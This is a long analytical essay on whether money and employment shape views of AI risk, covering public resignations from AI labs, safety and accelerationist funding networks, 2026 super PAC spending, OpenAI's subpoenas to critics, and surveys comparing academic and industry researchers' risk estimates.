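People who resign in public are not a random sample of the people who build AI. If five of a lab's 1,000 researchers resigned each year with a warning, the press would see the same five whether 50 or 500 of their colleagues shared their fear. Those who stay may be unworried, think they can do more good inside, or need the salary. Until 2024, some of those who had left OpenAI quietly were also bound by agreements they could not mention, so their silence does not show that they were content.

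The size of the sacrifice is often hard to measure too. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion in shares to investors. Someone who has already sold enough to live on may lose some comfort by resigning but will still be financially secure. Axios presumed that most earlier researchers who resigned over safety left after their stock had vested, so it considered Coxon's timing important.

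Leaving can also bring money or attention. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of resigning from OpenAI, when investors valued Anthropic at less than $20 billion. By September 2026 Anthropic was planning a listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion, so his resignation may have been one of the best financial decisions of his life, though he could not have known that. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed from its superintelligence safety team in 2024, published a long essay on the coming race to superintelligence and then started an investment fund to bet on it. The fund had more than $1.5 billion by the following year. Coxon got a media tour, according to Gizmodo, which pointed out that he had revealed no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. A campaigner could value such attention whether he was sincere or vain.

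Kokotajlo's refusal is still hard to explain unless he was sincere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one sincere person in 20 would risk most of their wealth to stay free to criticise a company, and that one insincere person in 500 would do so in the hope of fame. If a listener starts at even odds, the probability that someone is sincere is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.002), or about 96 per cent, if they refuse to sign, and about 49 per cent if they sign. Signing is therefore almost no evidence either way. Hinton's resignation is weaker evidence of sincerity than Kokotajlo's refusal because he gave up less, and Coxon's falls somewhere between the two.

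Giving up money or changing sides doesn't make a person's forecasts more accurate. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. He knew the technology as well as anyone and had no obvious reason to lie, but hospitals still employ radiologists ten years later. Kokotajlo and Erdil were both apparently sincere in 2023, and each has since staked his career on his view of AI. Their forecasts differed by a factor of ten, so at least one of them was badly wrong.

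## Who pays for the argument

Donations allowed Daniel Kokotajlo to keep forecasting after he left OpenAI. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away Jaan Tallinn's money, granted his AI Futures Project about $2 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project*. Most people who argue about AI full time depend on a donor, an employer or an investor, and each camp cites the other's funding as proof of bad faith.

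### Grants to safety groups

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, remains the main funder of AI safety work. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025. AI received about a third of Coefficient Giving's total giving in 2025, which its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts at over $1 billion.

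Tallinn's fund is much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives an expected total of $34.92 million for that round. Twelve outside "recommenders" estimated how much good extra money would do at each applicant, Tallinn added his own estimates, and the fund calculated the grants from both.

The grants also fund policy staff and journalism. Open Philanthropy was an early funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays people with technical training to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A large funder of AI safety work also supports the journalism centre where Justen works. A Horizon fellow may give a senator sound advice, but the senator is probably more likely to hear about the risk of extinction than if a civil rights foundation had paid the fellow's salary.

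Grants on this scale are also an incentive. In 2026, warning about superintelligence is a profession with a billion-dollar budget, so choosing it as a career is weaker evidence of what someone believes than it was in 2005, when there was little money to hope for.

### Public First and its unnamed donors

American law forbids charities to support candidates, so money for elections goes through other organisations. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums for or against candidates, as long as it reports its donors and doesn't coordinate with the candidates. A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit that can campaign on issues and give money to super PACs without publicly naming its donors.

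Former members of Congress Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, founded Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic (2026) gave it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, and barred it from using either gift to influence elections. The group said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

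The group has three super PACs, one of which supports Democrats and another Republicans. It had transferred about $23.3 million to those two by 30 September, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). If the group kept to Anthropic's condition, all of that came from other donors, most of whom the public cannot identify. When the known sum was only $5.5 million, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* pointed out the irony that a group demanding transparency from AI companies was hiding its own donors. Anthropic's condition also matters less than it seems to, because the group can pay its policy staff with Anthropic's money and spend more of its other donations on elections.

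Some donors gave to the super PACs directly, so their names are public. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists $1 million from Dario Amodei, $999,900 from Peter Lofgren, who is on Anthropic's technical staff, and $400,000 from Jan Leike. Self-interest could explain these donations if the donors expected the resulting rules to hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. Unless they also own Anthropic shares, it works less well for Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind, who gave $250,000, or for Todor Markov, who gave $50,000 to each of the two partisan super PACs while his employer, Meta, was funding the opposite campaign.

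### Leading the Future and its allies

Leading the Future, the largest network on the accelerationist side, began in August 2025. Its stated mission, quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), is to "oppose policies that stifle innovation" or that help China overtake the United States in AI. In practice, it mainly wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws.

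Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker that the writer Molly White runs, gives the dates of its largest donations:

- 22 August 2025: Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz give $12.5 million each.
- 12 September 2025: Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, give $12.5 million each.
- 11 February 2026: Andreessen and Horowitz give another $12.5 million each.

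These four people supplied $75 million of the $80.8 million that the network's super PACs raised. Brockman gives in a "personal capacity", and OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms. But candidates can hardly see the company as neutral when Brockman, its president, is one of the biggest donors in the race.

Transformer credits Leading the Future with disclosing every donor to its super PACs, which Public First does not do. But Leading the Future also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that can keep its donors secret. In April 2026 Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), far more than its super PACs ever reported. It also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026),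 which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

Meta runs its own operation, mostly in state politics. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that Meta had put $45 million into one super PAC to fight state AI bills and was putting $65 million into two more. Another ally, Innovation Council Action, supports the Trump administration's approach to AI. Longtime Trump adviser Taylor Budowich leads the group, which doesn't disclose its donors.

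Companies also lobby officials directly. In 2024, Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000, though Meta's figure includes lobbying on subjects other than AI. The Brennan Center (2025) found that much of the AI plan the White House published in July 2025 echoed industry lobbyists' talking points. The lobbyists may have persuaded the White House, or the White House may already have agreed with them.

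### Which totals measure the same thing

Comparing Coefficient Giving's $1 billion with Leading the Future's $80.8 million does not show that the doomers are outspending everyone, because much of the $1 billion pays for experiments, computer security and training. The closest equivalent on the other side would be what AI companies and their investors spend on engineers, conferences and publicity, which nobody reports as advocacy. The political totals are also incomplete. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (2026) explains that the full amount of corporate spending on the elections is unknown because groups such as 501(c)(4)s can conceal where their money comes from.

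Independent expenditures, the money super PACs spend for or against particular candidates, are a fairer comparison. Both networks have to report them to the Federal Election Commission. Citation Needed's *Networks* gives figures for both networks in July 2026, in millions of dollars. The totals are slightly higher than the sums of the categories.

| Independent expenditures | Leading the Future | Public First |
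|---|---|---|
| Supporting Democrats | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| Supporting Republicans | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| Opposing Democrats | 8.0 | 0 |
| Opposing Republicans | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total | 24.7 | 20.8 |

By early December, Leading the Future had spent $37.6 million and Public First's two partisan super PACs about $26.4 million. Yet Fortune (2026) had reported in June that "pro-safety" groups were ahead, with nearly $28 million against $22 million, probably because its figure for the safety side included groups outside the Public First network. Leading the Future outspent its direct rival, but the two camps as a whole were closer. Neither camp's total includes Meta's spending in the states.

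### The elections of 2026

More than half of Public First's spending through late October went to supporting Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law and was running in the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Citation Needed's *Public First* shows $13.2 million in support, and Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates that the contest accounted for $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat did not give Leading the Future an ally.

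In March, three Republicans whom Leading the Future supported in Texas and North Carolina won or advanced in their primaries, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). But as voters turned against data centres, both networks avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

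The table shows seven contested races. The figures come from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) and *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Some of the money went to the candidates' earlier primaries.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | | Annie Andrews (D) |
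| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | | Sam Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | | Don Davis (D) |
| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Jared Moskowitz (D) |
| Alabama, 2nd District | | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Colorado, 8th District | | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
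| Nebraska, Senate | | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Pete Ricketts (R) |

Leading the Future got the result it wanted in one of its four races, and Public First did in two of its four. These results are weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation, because six of the seven Republicans lost regardless of which network supported or opposed them. South Carolina is a partial exception, since Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and so made the industry's support a reason to vote against the candidate who received it.

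Either network could still claim a good win rate by counting safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes this as a habit of the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs, on which Leading the Future modelled itself. These PACs back near-certain winners with small sums, partly to reward loyalty. AI companies and executives also gave directly to politicians in safe seats. According to Citation Needed's *Elections*, they gave $108,887 to Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, and $104,300 to Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader. Donors who give almost equal amounts to both leaders probably want access more than a particular election result.

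Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Even so, the donations are good evidence of the donors' incentives. Andreessen and Horowitz probably wouldn't have given $50 million if they thought regulation made no difference to them. They may have been worried about their investments, American technology, or both, and the filings don't show which.

### OpenAI asks who is paying its critics

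In 2025 OpenAI used the courts to find out who was funding its opponents. As it fought Elon Musk's lawsuit to stop it from becoming a more conventional for-profit company, OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the change. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, said a sheriff's deputy had brought one to his home at dinner time. In it, OpenAI asked for private messages about SB 53, a bill Encode was supporting.

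Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case, which raised fair questions about who was funding Encode and whether it was working with him. He said subpoenas to outsiders were a normal part of a lawsuit. Calvin answered that Musk did not fund Encode, which had also criticised Musk's AI company. Encode refused to hand over the messages, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied to its objection.

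OpenAI was entitled to ask whether Musk had paid for the brief, but it did not need messages about a state safety bill to find out, and it seems not to have pressed for them after Encode objected. It is therefore at least as plausible that OpenAI wanted to put pressure on a critic as that it wanted to learn about Musk's role. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and said he might be risking his career by writing it.

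OpenAI also subpoenaed Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, a small nonprofit that monitors AI companies. He said the company had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. A year later, he was investigating the other side's connections.

### Thayer's network and Johnston's

Parker Thayer's theory about Jacob Coxon's resignation is based on who shared the announcement first. Ough reports that Thayer found "AI doomers" had amplified it in the first minutes, when X's algorithm determines how widely to show a post. He then traced their funding to networks that included Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The main donors behind these, Dustin Moskovitz and Tallinn, are also investors in Anthropic.

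The Capital Research Center's *CRC in the News* identifies Thayer as the organisation's investigative researcher. The Center studies charities, mostly liberal ones, from a free-market point of view. It says it gets its income from individuals, foundations and corporations and takes no government money (Capital Research Center, 2025).

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, made a similar argument about the people attacking Coxon and his supporters. Using keyword searches and AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 posts on X and identified dozens of accounts spreading the attacks. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety is tied to the "woke left", and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for some time, but their use rose sharply after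 Coxon resigned.

Johnston attributed much of the activity to an overlapping network of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups, including Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz and the *All-In* podcast. He concluded that the charge of running an influence campaign applies to the accusers as well as their targets. His own group depends on donations, and donors to a watchdog for AI companies are likely to distrust those companies already.

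Both men chose accounts that had taken part in the argument. A search for posts attacking safety advocates is bound to find accounts that attack them, and it will find more in a week when many people are arguing about AI. To show that industry allies were unusually active, Johnston would have needed to know what share of people who regularly post about AI have industry ties, and to run the same search on Coxon's supporters, whose posts must have risen just as sharply. Thayer made no such comparison in the other direction.

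A shared funder is also less of a coincidence than it looks in a field with few funders. Suppose, with an invented figure, that one foundation supports 60 per cent of the accounts that regularly post about AI safety, and that three of them independently share a post. The probability that at least two of the three have that foundation in common is

3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.432 + 0.216 = 0.648

or about 65 per cent, without anyone having coordinated anything. The same is true of people with ties to Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in a great many technology companies.

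People who share a funder don't necessarily take orders from it or agree with it. Longterm Wiki lists grants from Tallinn's fund to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank that favours technological progress, and to a "Responsible AI Lab" at Cornell. The founders of Mechanize previously worked at Epoch with money from a safety funder.

Some of the evidence on each side is stronger than this. Leading the Future exists to fight AI regulation, so when its own account attacks safety advocates, there is no need to infer that someone is secretly directing the attack. On the other side, if a public relations firm was booking Coxon's interviews, as alleged, that would be stronger evidence of coordination than Thayer's account of who shared the post. Johnston also reports facts that don't fit his theory. Some of the most active critics had no known ties to the industry,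 and a few were on the left and dismissed the danger as industry hype. Critics like these could be unpaid allies recruited by a campaign, or people who already shared a common opinion.

Public First's spending counts against Thayer's suggestion that the safety network was working for the Democrats. By late October it had spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats, but $13.2 million of that was for Bores. In other races it had spent $2.4 million supporting Democrats and $6.5 million supporting Republicans.

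### Attacks on METR

METR, the evaluator that works inside Anthropic, was another of the nine targets. Johnston thinks critics attacked it because Amodei's essay on pacing had proposed giving such groups access to the labs. Some critics objected to its funding. METR takes no payment from the labs for its evaluations, but in 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme that TED runs.

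The critics are right that somebody has to pay an evaluator, and that donors who care about AI safety are more likely to do it. But payment from the labs would create a worse conflict of interest, and a government agency would depend on whoever was president. A better test of bias is whether METR's findings suit its donors. In October, METR judged that the overall risk from Anthropic's models was low, which an alarmist donor would not have wanted to hear.

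### The White House joins in

President Trump wrote that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". Around the same time, according to Johnston, the White House reposted a Pentagon account's post saying that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". These posts gave the backlash a much larger audience than any advocacy group could have, and they turned a dispute about AI risk into one about loyalty.

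The White House also had a relationship with Thayer's employer. Politico (2026) reported in June that the Capital Research Center's president had for months been briefing Trump administration officials on particular liberal nonprofits, and had recently met senior White House staff. He had handed out material on the Southern Poverty Law Center, which the Justice Department indicted for fraud in April. This doesn't show that anyone in government asked Thayer to investigate Coxon's supporters. But if safety advocates count as a "network" because they share a funder, the Center and the White House should too, after months of briefings.

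Money connects the White House to the accelerationists too. According to the Brennan Center, MAGA Inc., the main pro-Trump super PAC, raised a record $200 million within months of the 2024 election. The Brockmans later gave it $25 million. Trump may have called the fears a hoax to please such donors, but he may also believe it or dislike the people raising the alarm. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps much like Anthropic's embedded evaluators, so his posts were a poor guide to his administration's policy.

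### What funding can establish

Financial records are good evidence of how much donors have extended each camp's reach. Without Coefficient Giving, there would be fewer safety researchers and fewer people in Washington who had heard their arguments, and Leading the Future would barely exist without Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans. The records can also show how much a group depends on particular donors. A think tank with one large donor risks more by offending that donor than a group with a thousand small donors risks by offending one of them, as does a super PAC that gets nearly all its money from four people.

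Donors also influence who gets hired. A foundation that mostly funds people who share its fears can, over ten years, fill a profession with such people without asking anyone to change their mind. Leading the Future can likewise choose staff and candidates who already share its views.

None of this shows that anyone is lying. Leike and Andreessen both spent money on opinions they already held. Leike had quit his job at OpenAI over safety before he donated to Public First, and Andreessen had published his defence of AI two years before he paid for Leading the Future.

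## Whether researchers' views of risk differ by employer

Most AI researchers have never given money to a super PAC or resigned in public, so outsiders have little evidence of their motives. But several teams have surveyed large numbers of them. If pay shapes views of AI risk, researchers at AI companies should answer differently from researchers at universities. They should be more worried than academics if their companies profit from fear, and less worried if a slowdown would cost their companies money.

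Anonymous surveys may show whether researchers have come to believe what suits their employers, but not whether they would say the same to a journalist. A researcher who privately thinks the danger is imaginary gains nothing by exaggerating it in such a survey.

### What worries researchers most

The largest survey comes from University College London. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and they did not pay participants. Of the 4,260 people whose answers they analysed, 77 per cent worked at universities or research organisations and the rest in industry or government.

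One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 respondents answered it. The team sorted the answers into 51 categories, sometimes putting one answer into two or three. The table gives ten of the categories.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
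| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan's team concluded that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and worry about how people will use it.

The 3.4 per cent figure depends partly on how the team defined its categories. A researcher who feared that AI would escape human control but didn't mention extinction could be counted under "alignment and control" instead. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 per cent figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment. The last five rows of the table add up to 12 per cent, though this counts some answers twice and includes a few that barely expressed worry. But anyone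 who merges those categories should also merge the various kinds of misuse, which appeared in nearly a quarter of the answers. On any fair count, most researchers named something other than a loss of control.

Another result fits less well with the "normal technology" conclusion. Of the researchers surveyed, 51 per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed. The team didn't define the term, so some of those who agreed may have had something modest in mind. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 per cent against 1 per cent). They were also much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Doomers and accelerationists both believe that very powerful AI is coming, and that belief seems to encourage both camps' views among ordinary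 researchers too.

### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers for forecasts since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports its October 2023 survey. The team wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in one of six leading conferences and journals in 2022, and offered them $50 each. About 15 per cent, or 2,778 people, replied.

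Some respondents were asked how likely it was that AI would one day cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Others saw a version limited to the next 100 years, or one about humans failing to control AI. Everyone was also asked how likely it was that the long-run outcome would be "extremely bad", with extinction as an example. The median answer was 10 per cent for one of these four questions and 5 per cent for the other three. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent.

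The next survey, in 2024, had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes their answers in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". According to Alexander, over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and 72 per cent wanted AI safety research to be a higher priority.

Two surveys of AI researchers in the same year seem to disagree. More than half of the researchers in one survey thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance of something like human extinction, while about 3 per cent in the other named it as their greatest worry.

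### How both results can be true

The surveys asked different questions, so their results could differ even if the researchers' views did not. For example, 100 researchers might all think there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will eventually destroy humanity and a 95 per cent chance that it will fill the next election with lies. All 100 might name the lies as their greatest worry, because they are nearly certain and close at hand. The results would then show nobody most worried about extinction, even though every one of them would put its probability at 10 per cent if asked.

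Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) put both kinds of question to one group in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts rated the likely severity of 24 risks over five years and picked the three that concerned them most. Unsafe use and overreliance on AI ranked eighth among their concerns but 20th for severity. Competition between developers was level with the most severe risks but was not among the top five concerns. These differences may partly reflect the study's design, since the experts rated severity only for risks they knew well but could choose their concerns from the whole list.

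People can also expect AI to turn out well and still think it might go terribly wrong. In O'Donovan's survey, 87 per cent of researchers thought AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of those optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. O'Donovan's team cites a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group, about 41 per cent, saw both high risks and high benefits.

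Most academics do not put the probability of extinction near zero, which is evidence against the claim that AI companies invented the fear to sell products. But critics who say that extinction takes up too much of the public debate can fairly cite the 3 per cent figure, since newspapers give extinction far more attention than most researchers seem to.

### The quarrel over method

O'Donovan's team thinks the framing of the AI Impacts survey undermines its findings, because asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. The team also notes that AI Impacts is an organisation "with a focus on existential risk". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticises the framing and repeats the charge that such speculation distracts from discrimination and other present harms.

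Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers many such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, but says people had often assumed that nobody who works in AI was worried about extinction. If that were true, the public would have good reason to relax, but even rough forecasts are enough to show that it is false.

People who say "5 per cent" may mean something far smaller. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, one group read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before giving their answers as "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. Grace replies that someone who meant 0.0001 per cent would round it to 0 or 1, not 5, and that she knows of no other study with such a large effect. This is a reasonable defence of the median, but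 it leaves plenty of doubt about what any single figure means.

She also concedes that "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers much besides extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and the share who expect literal extinction may be low. People who cite the survey as showing that half of AI researchers see a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone therefore overstate its findings.

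AI Impacts has its own complaints about the London survey. Grace says it had a response rate of 4 per cent, while O'Donovan's team says 7.6 per cent. They differ mostly in whom they count. Of the 99,516 people contacted, 7,595 (7.6 per cent) started the survey and 4,260 (4.3 per cent) were included in the final analysis. Counting everyone who started, AI Impacts had a response rate of 15 per cent in 2023, about twice as high. Grace also objects that the London team did not explain how it chose whom to contact and apparently discarded a fifth of the completed surveys. The team does explain its choice in the 2026 paper, and says it kept only completed surveys from people who had ticked a consent form, which may account for the discarded ones.

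A low response rate can make survey results very misleading, but only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, answering a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey before the event began, gave an average estimate of 50.5 per cent. The AI researchers' average answer to the original question was 16.2 per cent. The wording had changed slightly and two years had passed, but much of the gap probably comes from who chooses to attend an evening about AI and extinction.

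AI Impacts did more than O'Donovan's team to guard against self-selection. Its invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95 per cent of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Only about 10 per cent said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of very advanced AI. Even if all of them were safety campaigners who gave the highest risk estimates, removing them would put the new median at about the 45th percentile of the original answers, which was still 5 per cent. The median was also 5 per cent among people who had thought little or not at all about the subject. Worried people are therefore unlikely to have produced this result by responding in disproportionate numbers.

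Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 survey. Grace says money for such work is easy to find, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias if she meant to bias the results to please a donor. This is a good answer to the suspicion that she adjusted the results. But O'Donovan objects to the question itself, and a funder who worries about extinction is more likely to pay for surveys that ask about it.

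### Academics and company researchers compared

Alexander claims that outside experts are just as worried as company staff. He cites the 2024 survey, whose respondents he describes as mostly academics, and well-known individuals such as Hinton and Bengio. This evidence shows that many academics are worried, but he gives no figure for company staff, so it doesn't show that the two groups are equally worried.

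In the 2023 survey, academics and industry researchers both gave a median probability of 5 per cent for human extinction or similar disempowerment. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to divide 100 per cent among five possible outcomes of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. Industry researchers gave slightly more to the good outcomes, with a median of 30 per cent for "on balance good" against 25 per cent among academics. The medians for the bad outcomes were identical.

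The median chance that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome also stayed at 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while AI went from a promising research field to one of the largest investments in the world. If financial stakes strongly affected researchers' beliefs in either direction, one might expect the median to have changed over those seven years. However, most of the respondents were academics, who may have gained little from the investment.

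O'Donovan's survey had a similar result. Karanam reports that the share of respondents who named existential risk was consistent between academia and industry. This is limited evidence, because the survey could easily miss a real difference of one percentage point, which would be a third of the overall share. If people outside universities answered the question as often as everyone else, about 850 of them answered it and only about 30 named existential risk.

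The two groups did differ on other questions. A larger share of company researchers than university researchers thought the public was too worried about AI. Hardly any company researchers named AI's environmental effects as their main worry, compared with 2 per cent of university researchers. Both differences may arise because people play down the harms their employers cause. A simpler explanation could also account for them: people who think AI is harmful avoid working for companies that make it.

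Company researchers were also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7 per cent against 4 per cent). This counts against the idea that ordinary staff join in their employers' salesmanship, since hype is supposed to benefit those employers. But the category covered complaints about exaggerated fears as well as exaggerated promises, so some of the 7 per cent may have been complaining about doomers. One respondent in this category disliked people who see AI as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". Company researchers were also slightly more worried about jobs (9 per cent against 7 per cent), although talk of lost jobs is bad publicity for an AI company.

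Alexander is therefore right about the most important point. If the fear had begun as corporate advertising, company researchers should be more worried than academics, and nothing in these surveys suggests that they are. If anything, they are a little less worried, which gives slight support to the charge against accelerationists. But Alexander's claim is about the large AI companies, and "industry" in a survey can include banks, carmakers and hospital software firms.

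### Safety researchers stand apart

A much smaller survey, Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), separated people by the kind of work they did. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had written conference papers, and got 111 responses (about 10 per cent). Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average answers to four of the statements.

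| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Powerful AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Industry researchers were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, but they were the least likely of any group to call safety work a waste of time. Neither difference means much. Allowing for rounding, the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh and the industry researchers' are all multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests that the groups had about seven and 14 people. With so few industry researchers, a gap of 0.3 between them and the academics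 could easily be chance.

The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is far larger, at 1.7 points or more on the first statement. So in this survey, people's research area predicted their views much better than whether they worked for a university or a company. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which trains people in AI safety and funded the study, so they may be more alarmed than safety researchers elsewhere.

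Field argues that sceptics doubt the danger because they don't know the arguments for it. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. People who knew the safety literature were less likely to dismiss the danger. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

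The causation could just as well run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about instrumental convergence than people who think the subject is silly. Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents read one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Their opinions hardly changed either way. Reading a few pages is no substitute for knowing the literature, but the result is some evidence that unfamiliarity isn't the whole explanation. AI Impacts found that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave risk estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of people who hadn't. In 2023 the medians were 9 and 5 per cent respectively, a much smaller gap than Field's averages might suggest.

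### The missing people

Staff at the frontier labs have the clearest financial interest in AI, but these surveys provide very little evidence about their views. The Delphi study drew its 272 experts from universities, companies, governments and civil society and reports their answers only in aggregate, so it can't show whether frontier staff answered differently. The experts are also unlikely to be typical, because Saeri and colleagues recruited them partly through referrals and a public self-nomination form. They acknowledge that such experts may be more worried than most. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new measures. Catastrophes included outcomes far short of extinction, such as a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion.

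The larger surveys have a similar gap. In 2023 AI Impacts checked a sample of the people who had ignored its invitation and found that industry researchers were 61 per cent as likely to respond as the average person it contacted. Both AI Impacts and O'Donovan's team looked for researchers through their published papers, so a lab employee who works on unreleased models and publishes nothing would not have been invited. O'Donovan's team expects finding researchers this way to become harder as companies grow more secretive.

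A small group can disappear inside a larger one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of frontier lab staff would give at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction, but only 45 per cent of other industry researchers would. If one industry respondent in 20 works at a frontier lab, the share for industry as a whole is

0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 45% = 45.75%

which no survey of this size could distinguish from 45 per cent. The matching medians for academia and industry are therefore compatible with a large difference at the labs, in either direction.

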